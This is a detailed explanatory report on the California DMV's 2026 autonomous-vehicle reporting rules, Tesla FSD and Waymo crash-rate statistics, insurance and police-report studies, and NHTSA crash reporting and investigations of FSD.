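Under the old crash rule, a company had ten days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage, according to the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*.

Section 227.54 now requires companies to send the DMV the same report on each California crash that they send to the federal government, by the same deadlines. If the federal order ends, California will continue to apply the June 2025 version. The state's definition of a reportable crash is therefore the federal one.

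The car must also save its sensor data from at least the last 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The DMV can request video and a record of the steering and braking commands. For a car with a test driver, 30 seconds of data would usually show whether the software reacted to the hazard. The rule does not mention video of the driver's face, though such video supplied some of the most important evidence about the crash in Tempe.

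### When the reports begin

Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies must report system failures, immobilizations, miles and hard braking during testing. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the DMV should have had complete reports for September and October by the start of December.

The last annual report under the old rule covered driving up to November 30, 2025. On the same assumption, the new system covers test driving starting nearly nine months later, and the rules don't require companies to report on the months in between. A company whose software got worse in the spring of 2026 may never have to report the decline.

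The two series also measure different things. If a company reported 100 disengagements in its last year under the old rule and 20 system failures in its first year under the new one, no one could tell from the drop whether its software had improved.

The reporting sections also do not require the DMV to publish what it receives. Companies can mark information as confidential, and the public may be able to get the redacted version through a records request. The DMV published the old reports every year, and the new ones will be much less useful to outsiders if it does not publish them too.

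### Cars in commercial service

Under the old rule, a company stopped reporting disengagements when its cars moved from testing to commercial service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* now requires operators of commercial robotaxis to report their miles and immobilizations every quarter.

The DMV first proposed monthly reports for these cars, then quarterly ones due about 30 days after the quarter ended. The final due dates are the last day of each quarter: March 31, June 30, September 30 and December 31. Read literally, this requires a company to report on a quarter before it is over. The first report covers the first full quarter after the rules took effect, probably July to September 2026.

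Robotaxis have no test driver, so their failures don't show up as takeovers. If a robotaxi's main sensor fails and the car parks itself safely at the kerb, the company has nothing to include in its regular reports. This omission is defensible, because the car handled the failure as a Level 4 car should. But engineers and regulators would normally want to know about such near misses, and a sudden increase in them could be an early sign of trouble.

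For Level 3 cars, the company reports cases where the person in the driver's seat takes over because of a system failure. If the car is privately owned, the company can leave out the time, place and vehicle identification number to protect the owner's privacy.

The new rules don't change the California Public Utilities Commission's own requirements for robotaxi companies (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

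### Five events under both rules

The table applies both sets of rules to five invented events in a test car with a driver on board. The third column follows the DMV's 2026 description of the old rule, under which any deactivation counted.

| Event | Old rule, by its text | Old rule, as the DMV described it | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laser sensor fails, the car sounds an alert and the driver takes over | Report | Report | Report as a system failure |
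| The car enters a turn-only lane by mistake and the driver takes over to stay on the route | No report, unless it was unsafe | Report | Depends on whether the mistake is a malfunction |
| The driver takes over near a school because children are close to the road, though the car is driving well | Arguable | Report | No report |
| On a road with a 45 mph limit, the car brakes for a shadow and slows from 45 to 36 mph in two-thirds of a second; the driver leaves the software on | No report | No report | Report as hard braking |
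| The test ends and the driver switches to manual | No report | Report | No report |

A car that brakes suddenly for a shadow can be hit from behind. The old rule didn't require companies to report such braking if the driver left the software on. The new rules do, but they wouldn't if the road had a 30 mph limit.

Most takeovers like the one in the school example prevent nothing, but a few prevent a serious crash, and nobody can tell which without examining the recording. Under the new rules, only the company would examine it, and it may not, while the state sees only the cases that the company classifies as failures.

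### What counts as a malfunction

The lane mistake is the hardest of the five to classify. Every part of the car worked, but the software made a poor choice. That is a "malfunction" only if the word covers bad driving as well as broken equipment.

A company could argue for the narrow meaning because safety engineers distinguish between a system that breaks and one that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The DMV's rules make this distinction elsewhere, requiring a company's safety case to cover both "functional safety", which concerns faults, and "safety of the intended function", which concerns dangers that arise without a fault. A company could also argue that one bad decision does not stop the software from driving "on a sustained basis".

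The broad meaning also has good support. The definition includes situations in which the software's driving is "degraded or inhibited", and the listed causes include weather, construction and other road users' actions, none of which is a broken part. The DMV also says it wants to learn about safety-critical failures, and software that drives towards a pedestrian is clearly one.

In the Tempe crash, no part of Uber's software was broken, but its engineers had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. If the test driver had looked up in time and braked, California's old rule would have covered the takeover, because safe operation clearly required it. Under the new rule, a company in Uber's position could claim that its software had not malfunctioned.

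Wrong predictions and poor planning were the most common failures in the California reports for 2022 and 2023. Under the narrow reading of the reporting requirement, companies could leave many of these failures out.

To see how much discretion each rule gives, suppose a fleet has 100 takeovers in a year. Ten follow an equipment fault or software crash, 40 follow a dangerous driving mistake, and 50 are precautionary.

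| | Strictest reading | Most generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 100 | 50 |
| New rule | 50 | 10 |

For the same driving, one company could report twice as many events as another under the old rule, and five times as many under the new one. The DMV has ended the dispute over precautionary takeovers but started one over driving mistakes, which are more important.

Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading. When a company applies to put its cars into commercial service, it must submit its reportable system failures from the previous year, and a shorter list looks better. The DMV can suspend a deployment permit if a company submits misleading information, including in its data reports. But this deters companies only if the DMV can show that an omission was misleading, which is difficult when the definition supports two readings.

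The DMV supplies a reporting template with a data dictionary that it says covers formats, field names and units. A page of worked examples would do more to clarify which takeovers companies must report. The DMV could also ask each company for a random sample of its unreported takeovers and check how the company classified them.

### Why the DMV changed its mind

The DMV's April 2025 draft kept disengagement reports. Companies objected, and the DMV revised the text twice, in December 2025 and January 2026, before adopting it.

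Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all record similar moments when the software stops driving. They considered disengagements the least connected to safety of the three, because test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* adds that commenters thought the old reports could be burdensome. The DMV accepted these arguments and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety performance.

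The companies were right about much of this, because counting every cautious takeover penalises careful companies. A driver can now take over near a school without adding to any figure the state collects.

Their claim that the three measures capture similar moments is weaker. Under the old text, disengagements included any takeover needed for safety, even if nothing had malfunctioned. In those moments the human driver made up for the software, and a regulator deciding whether a car is ready to drive without a human should care about them more than almost anything else.

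Some public bodies thought the DMV had conceded too much to the industry on another subject. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected to the revised draft because it no longer required an external signal showing emergency crews when the software was on and when the car would stay stopped. The agency wrote that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" and that the deletions would make emergency responses more hazardous.

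The DMV conceded some points, but it kept the monthly reporting requirement for test cars and refused to let companies use simulations to excuse a system failure.

### What the DMV can do with the information

Before the new rules, the DMV's main sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. A California State Assembly committee paper describes the case of Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving cars. Errors caused the software in one of its cars to switch off, and the car quickly hit barriers in the road. The DMV reinstated the company's permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver.

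The new rules let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. It can limit the number of cars, or the areas, hours, weather or types of road in which they drive, or require a person on board. It can impose restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. A company with a deployment permit can then request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

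For example, the DMV could bar a company's cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets. The company could then keep operating where the DMV has no immediate concern, so the DMV may be willing to act sooner than if it could only shut down the whole service.

The DMV also gets information that the companies do not control. Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a car in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. If an officer issues a notice because a test car ran a red light, the DMV will learn of it even if the company decides that the software did not malfunction. An officer has to be present, so the notices will cover only a small share of violations.

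The DMV can also ask a company about an incident after a credible report from the public or on a public website. It could use these requests to check whether companies are interpreting "malfunction" too narrowly, starting with incidents that appear in a video but not in the company's reports.

### The gap for cars that owners supervise

If the same five events had happened to an owner using FSD Supervised, Tesla would not have had to report any of them to the DMV, because California's testing and deployment reports cover Levels 3 to 5 and Tesla's system is Level 2.

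Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for 2025 because the miles its owners supervised did not count, and neither did any that its employees drove with the software classed as Level 2. A reader who compares Tesla's zero with the millions of miles Waymo reported would learn about the companies' legal categories but almost nothing about their software.

The rationale for the exemption is that a Level 2 driver is legally driving, and most Level 2 systems do little more than keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. If companies had to report every takeover in every car with such a system, they would produce a huge amount of data about drivers who just wanted to change lanes.

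The case against requiring reports is much weaker for software that drives from one parking space to another. It has to predict pedestrians and choose lanes just as a test car does, and the person supervising it has less training than a test driver. Privacy is not a decisive objection, because the DMV has already worked out how to collect reports that omit the time, the place and the vehicle's identity for privately owned Level 3 cars. California could require reports of miles and hard-braking events from advanced Level 2 systems with the same details left out, although the DMV might need new legislation.

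The DMV could instead decide that a system is not Level 2. The new definition covers vehicles that are capable of Level 3 to 5 driving or "designed with the goal" of it. When classifying a vehicle, the DMV may consider evidence beyond the company's description, such as demonstrations and media coverage.

It is unclear how broadly this applies. If a carmaker showed its software driving an empty car across a city, the DMV could treat that as evidence of what the software was designed to do. The carmaker could reply that the version in customers' cars still needs supervision. Videos of owners asleep at the wheel would be weaker evidence, because they show how people misuse a system, not what its maker designed it to do.

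Reclassification could also leave owners unable to use the feature until the carmaker obtained a permit, because California allows driving in autonomous mode on public roads only under its permit rules. A regulator may hesitate to do that to a very large number of drivers just to get better data.

The DMV has been more willing to act on the names Tesla gives its software. California prohibits a manufacturer from advertising a car as autonomous unless the car meets the legal definition and the manufacturer has a permit. The ban also covers terms that would probably lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

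In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 an administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was deceptive and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and that it would not suspend the company's licences.

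The marketing case and the reporting exemption both rest on the premise that a Tesla with this software needs a human driver. If the car could safely drive itself, the old names would have been less misleading, but Tesla would have needed a permit and would have had to file reports. Tesla accepts that a human must supervise the software, so the software stays outside the reporting rules. The case changed the wording that buyers see but did not require Tesla to report how often drivers have to take over.

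## What crash rates show about supervised driving

Tesla does not have to tell California how often owners take over from FSD Supervised, but it publishes how often they crash. A crash rate measures harm directly, so nobody has to judge whether a takeover was necessary. However, serious crashes are rare, so measuring their rate requires a very large number of miles driven. In a supervised car, the rate also depends on both the driver and the software.

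Suppose software errors cause one crash every 5 million miles in a supervised fleet. The software might make a dangerous error every 50,000 miles while drivers correct 99% of them, or every 500,000 miles while drivers correct 90%. Both give the same crash rate, but without drivers the car would crash ten times as often in the first case as in the second. The crash rate is the product in the earlier formula for unsaved failures, and it can't be separated into the software's error rate and the share of errors drivers miss without more data. A low crash rate is therefore reassuring about supervised driving, but it does not show how the car would do without a driver.

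### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. If a car has a probability *F* of a fatal failure in any one mile, it completes a mile without one with probability 1 − *F*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, a company needs a record so long that a car failing at rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

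(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*), or about 3/*F*

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Putting that rate into the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that record would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, would take about 11 billion miles. Comparing rates of more common events takes far fewer miles. The airbag row below uses the same formulas with Tesla's 2025 figures for manual driving in its own cars, and the other rows are from Kalra and Paddock.

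| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Airbag crash in a Tesla | 51 | 5.9 million | 244 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Counting airbag crashes is an imperfect substitute for counting deaths. If a two-tonne car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h, which may not set off an airbag. Software could therefore reduce airbag crashes while becoming more dangerous to pedestrians.

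Tesla has data from enough miles to study airbag crashes. Owners in North America drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD Supervised on Tesla's newer hardware in the first ten months of 2025. The worldwide total of more than 6.5 billion miles would probably also be enough to detect a halving of the death rate, which takes roughly 2 billion miles. But Tesla does not publish a death rate. The company argues that its cars' automatic reports do not record whether anyone died. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, replies that Tesla must report deaths to the federal regulator and could also use claims from its own insurance business.

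### What Tesla counts as a crash

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision sets off none of these but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

Tesla compares these collisions with those of two groups of its own cars driven manually. One group has active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The other consists mainly of early Model S and Model X cars without these features, and Tesla treats it as a stand-in for the average US car, which is now more than 12 years old. The table uses the first group and covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025.

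| Type of road | Collisions with FSD | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34 to 54%) |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55 to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41 to 57%) |
| Local street | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21 to 55%) |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. They are also much smaller than the sevenfold improvement that Tesla advertises.

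### Where the sevenfold figure comes from

Tesla's advertised figure compares FSD with an estimated US average of about one major collision every 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Combining this with the 2025 data shows how much of the gap comes from something other than FSD.

| | Miles per major collision | Improvement on the row above |
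|---|---|---|
| US average, by Tesla's estimate | 0.66 million | |
| Manual driving in a Tesla with active safety features | 1.97 million | 3.0 times |
| FSD, if owners used it on the same mix of roads as manual driving | 3.8 million | 1.9 times |
| FSD, on the roads where owners used it | 5.0 million | 1.3 times |

The three steps multiply to about 7.6. The first isn't due to FSD, which is off in both rows. The last arises because owners drive 63% of their FSD miles on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% of their manual miles. Only the middle step, a factor of 1.9, could be due to FSD. Koopman makes a similar comparison with Tesla's November 2025 figures and gets 1.8.

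Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid". It added the US average because Teslas share the road with other cars. To estimate that average, the company used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car needed towing, which it considers the closest match to its own definition. The federal data had no comparable split between highways and other roads, so Tesla used the split from its manual fleet. It also used that fleet's ratio of minor to major collisions to estimate minor collisions for the US, so that figure is not an independent measurement.

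A car may need a tow after a crash even if no airbag went off. Such a crash counts in the US average but not as a major collision for FSD, which makes FSD look better. However, many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes average US driving look safer than it is. Tesla acknowledges that such differences could skew the estimate either way.

Koopman also objects to the five-second window, because federal crash reports cover crashes in which the software was on within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla chose five seconds to give a driver time to recognise a hazard and take over. That window includes most crashes that follow last-moment braking, but it misses those in which a driver takes over in a confusing situation and crashes eight seconds later. Tesla could publish the crash rate for both windows.

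Some severe crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. This probably affects manual driving in Teslas too, so it is a bigger problem for comparisons with the US average than for comparisons within Tesla's fleet.

### Easier miles, newer cars and different drivers

Even the remaining factor of 1.9 may not all be due to FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its figures do not estimate cause and effect.

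Suppose a fifth of the miles on local streets are four times as dangerous as the rest, owners drive all of the dangerous miles by hand, and FSD makes no difference to safety. If FSD covers only a small share of all miles, its crash rate would still be about 38% lower than the manual rate, almost the whole reduction Tesla found on local streets. Real owners are unlikely to divide their miles so perfectly, and the 69% reduction on arterial roads would require a larger gap in danger between manual and FSD miles. But drivers do take over when a situation looks difficult, and Koopman cites reports that FSD switches off in sun glare.

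The cars and owners also differ between the FSD and manual groups. Tesla's FSD figures cover only cars with its Hardware 4 computer, introduced in 2023, while the manual group also includes older cars whose emergency braking may be worse. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers or live in areas with better roads. Comparing the same owners in the same cars, with the software on and off, would remove much of this problem, but drivers would still choose when to switch it on.

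Tesla's data are more informative about change over time. Outside highways, FSD had 77 major collisions in 134 million miles from January to October 2024, and 240 in 706 million miles in the same months of 2025. The rate fell by 41%, with a 95% range of about 24 to 54%. Tesla says drivers also disengaged the software less often over this period. If drivers became less attentive as the software improved, this did not cancel the benefit on those roads. On highways the rate rose by 17%, but the range runs from a 21% fall to a 75% rise, so it is unclear whether the driver and software together became safer there.

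Newer figures are harder to interpret. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026) writes that Tesla claimed nine times fewer major collisions in its October 2026 report. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September, well over twice as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than miles. Part of any rise in the crash rate comes from owners driving a larger share of their FSD miles off highways, 42% compared with 36% before. At Tesla's 2025 rates, that change alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%, so a much larger rise would need another explanation.

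European results are still sparse. EVwire reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,296 million kilometres of manual driving, so the collision rate was 4.1 times as high in manual driving. With only 12 FSD collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 7. An earlier ratio of 5.2 is well within that range, so the fall to 4.1 is not evidence that the software got worse.

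Tesla could run a much better test by offering free FSD to randomly chosen owners and comparing their crashes with a control group's, counting every crash whether the software was on or off. Using FSD mainly on easy roads would then no longer make it look safer. If owners with the offer used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved major collisions on those miles, their group would have 15% fewer major collisions overall. Detecting that difference would take about a billion miles in each group. Tesla's North American owners drive more than two billion miles by hand every month, and the company has run large free trials before.

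### Insurance claims and police reports

Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on a carmaker's own counts. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compares claims for cars with different features. IIHS (2024) summarises HLDI's results for partial automation (Level 2 software).

On 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, collision warning and emergency braking were associated with 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) found a 13% reduction for the same crash-avoidance features on 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, and 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. BMW's partial automation brought no significant further reduction. A previous HLDI bulletin had found early evidence that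 ProPILOT Assist prevented crashes, but the later claims analysis did not confirm it.

Insurance claims include many parking scrapes, which could hide a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examines the kinds of police-reported crashes that partial automation might prevent, using data from 17 US states. The table compares cars that had both partial automation and crash-avoidance features with cars that had only the crash-avoidance features.

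| | Motorways and similar roads (95% range) | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (45% fewer to no change) | 43% fewer (20 to 59% fewer) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 25% fewer (44% fewer to no change) | 31% fewer (7 to 49% fewer) |
| BMW, lane departures | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with partial automation crashed less often. But the reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the software, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. Headlights may be one factor, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones and the reduction in lane departures was largest after dark.

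If the slow-road difference reflects only the cars and their owners, dividing it out of the motorway result estimates the software's own effect on motorways. For rear-end crashes, the estimate is about 30% more crashes with partial automation, with a range from 17% fewer to twice as many. That range is too wide to show harm or rule out a benefit. Researchers who had not checked the slow roads could easily have been misled by the motorway result.

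Cicchino could not tell whether the software was on during a crash, or how many miles each car drove on each type of road. The systems were also early designs. Even perfect software of this kind could prevent few crashes, because only about 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were unintended lane departures or rear-end collisions on interstate highways. FSD also drives in cities, where it could both prevent and cause more crashes, so these studies are weak evidence of its effect on crashes.

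Other studies have found little benefit from motorway systems. Goodall, cited by Cicchino, adjusted Tesla's published Autopilot crash rates for road type and found a smaller difference than Tesla had reported. A study of GM's Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without it. This fits the NTSB's doubts about the safety benefits of hands-free systems. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018) was more favourable to Tesla, describing lower claims for damage to the owner's own car with Autopilot, though not for injuries or damage to others.

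The evidence for features that act only in an emergency is much stronger. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than those without, with a range of 29 to 64%. HLDI found up to 39% fewer claims for Mazdas with bundles of such features, according to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026). Buyers can get these features without software they need to supervise.

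Some insurance costs 50% less when FSD is driving, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla insurance gets 50% cheaper when FSD is driving*. The discount is some evidence that the insurer is confident in FSD, since it would lose money if it charged too little. But an insurer may also set a low price to attract customers before it has many claims to go on, so its loss records would be more useful than its prices.

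### Waymo's cars without drivers

Driverless cars avoid the problem of separating the software's performance from the supervisor's. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers.

These crashes were hard to compare with those of human drivers. During those years, companies had to report even minor contacts to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers report far less, and about half of all crashes are never reported to the police. The IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, then read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes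 on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard.

For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, Waymo's rate was roughly 60 to 76% lower. If filtering also left 22% of crashes for Waymo's driverless cars alone, they had about 290 crashes before filtering, or 5.8 per million miles. Comparing that unfiltered rate with the 4.06 for human drivers would have made Waymo look over 40% worse.

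The results varied by city, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Across all four cities, its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is 80%.

The filter may have counted too many of Waymo's crashes. The researchers included crashes that a reasonable person would report, but people often don't report such crashes because they want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Waymo's cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light impact can cause enough damage to exceed the reporting threshold.

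IIHS nevertheless criticizes the federal data. Companies must report crashes, but not miles driven or whether a person was supervising during those miles. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates for other companies. They also consider reading every crash description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened with a person supervising, and comparable mileage data for those cars would help show how supervision affects the crash rate.

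### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000, and estimates that this is about eight times the average rate for American drivers. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The early service had an employee in the passenger seat, so the software was not driving alone for all of these miles.

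The eightfold comparison sets crashes that a company must report against a human rate that omits many crashes drivers don't report, a mismatch the IIHS researchers worked to avoid. If 22% of the robotaxis' 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, that would be about three crashes, or 3.9 per million miles, compared with the human rate of 4.06 in the Waymo study. If half were serious enough, the robotaxis' rate would be about twice the human one. The true share may well be above 22%, because the federal government raised its damage threshold for reporting in 2025. Because there were so few crashes, the robotaxis could be somewhat safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

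*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Tesla was claiming more than 380,000 miles without supervision and "zero notable incidents". Even if "notable" covers every crash that a person would report to the police, the distance is short. At the human crash rate from the Waymo study, a driver would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without such a crash.

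Tesla has since launched the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. The cars had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That count means little without the distance the cars drove. If all eight crashes were serious enough for a police report, the crash rate would equal the human rate over 2 million miles and ten times the human rate over 200,000 miles.

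## What federal, European and Chinese regulators require of driver assistance

California's test reports leave out the Level 2 software that owners supervise, so most information about it comes from national regulators or carmakers. The United States lets carmakers sell driver assistance without approval, and investigates when crashes or complaints suggest a defect. The European Union requires approval before sale. China will apply a mandatory standard from January 2027.

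### Crash reports in place of approval

In the US, carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator, NHTSA, checks them once they are on the road, according to a comparison of the US and European systems by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Tesla can therefore send owners a new version of FSD Supervised without first showing NHTSA how well it drives or monitors the driver. If the software turns out to have a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, Tesla must recall the cars.

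This approach works only if NHTSA hears about trouble quickly. In 2021 it issued a Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash with Level 2 software if the software was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash did at least one of the following:

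- killed someone
- sent someone to hospital
- set off an airbag in any of the vehicles
- involved a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

The report is due five calendar days after the company learns of the crash. If the company later receives important new information, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. The rules are stricter for automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), as these invented events show.

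| Event | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The car scrapes a parked van and causes $3,000 of damage | No report | Monthly report |
| The car hits a wall and needs a tow, but no airbag goes off and nobody is hurt | No report | Within five days |
| The car knocks over a cyclist, who walks away with bruises | Within five days | Within five days |
| The driver takes over and 20 seconds later hits a car, whose airbag goes off | Within five days | Within five days |
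| The driver brakes just in time to miss a pedestrian | No report | No report |

A company cannot wait to confirm the facts before it reports a crash. A customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news article is enough to start the five-day reporting period. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In August 2025 the agency began investigating why Tesla had reported some crashes "several months or more" after they happened, according to Marquette (2025), in *NHTSA investigating why Tesla reported crashes late*.

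### What the federal crash data leave out

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so the data cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA wanted prompt notice of crashes that might reveal a defect, and an investigator can examine why a car ran a red light without knowing the fleet's mileage. The omission matters much more to anyone trying to find out whether the software makes driving safer.

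The order does not cover disengagements either, because only a crash triggers a report. If an owner has to correct a dangerous mistake by the software every week, those mistakes do not appear in the federal crash data. NHTSA may still learn of them if the owner complains, and it can open an investigation without a crash.

Even the crash counts are hard to compare, because some cars send their makers detailed data within moments of a crash and others send little or nothing. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 95 through its cars' data links and the other learns of 30 from owners, the first will appear to have about three times as many. This probably makes Tesla look worse in comparisons with carmakers that collect less data.

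Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and parts of the written description. Without the version, a reader may be unable to tell whether a crash involved FSD or the more basic Autopilot. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered redacted records when they identified three further deadly crashes in November.

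In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA that Tesla's safety claims had exposed "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data collection. The simplest improvement would be to require each carmaker to report the miles its cars drive each month with the software on. Tesla already publishes such totals, so it could hardly claim they are impossible to collect, though collecting them would be harder for a carmaker whose cars don't transmit data.

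### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

NHTSA's defect investigations usually start with a preliminary evaluation. If the evaluation supports the concern, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Two investigations of FSD are at different stages of this process.

The first investigation began in October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In the most common incidents, the car ran a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. Six of the crashes happened after a Tesla ran a red light. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there.

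At least some of the cars had stopped at the red light and then set off again. This error is hard to catch because a driver in a stationary car has little reason to expect danger. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared covers four metres in two seconds and nine metres in three, so even an alert driver might not stop it before it reaches the crossing traffic.

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for obeying traffic law. It is investigating whether some of FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond. If an error leaves no time to respond, drivers will fail to correct it almost every time, however closely they watch. Stricter attention warnings cannot solve that problem, so Tesla would have to improve the software's driving or make the car show its planned manoeuvres earlier.

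In December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). For each crash, Tesla must assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It must also supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes:

- what the software detected and what it planned to do
- whether the software classified the driver as attentive and detected hands on the wheel
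- when the car gave each alert
- when the driver steered, braked or accelerated

NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off. Published crash rates lack these data, with which investigators could distinguish a driver who wasn't watching from one who was watching but could not have avoided the crash.

Collecting the answers has been slow. In January 2026 Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). It then expected to process ten incidents a week for the detailed questions. NHTSA had 80 complaints and reports by December 2025, which alone could take eight weeks at that pace. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its relevant software changes. In late November, Osmonbekov described the investigation as still under way.

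### When the cameras cannot see

The second investigation concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that reduce what FSD's cameras can see. FSD uses no other sensors to sense the road ahead, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and on March 18, 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

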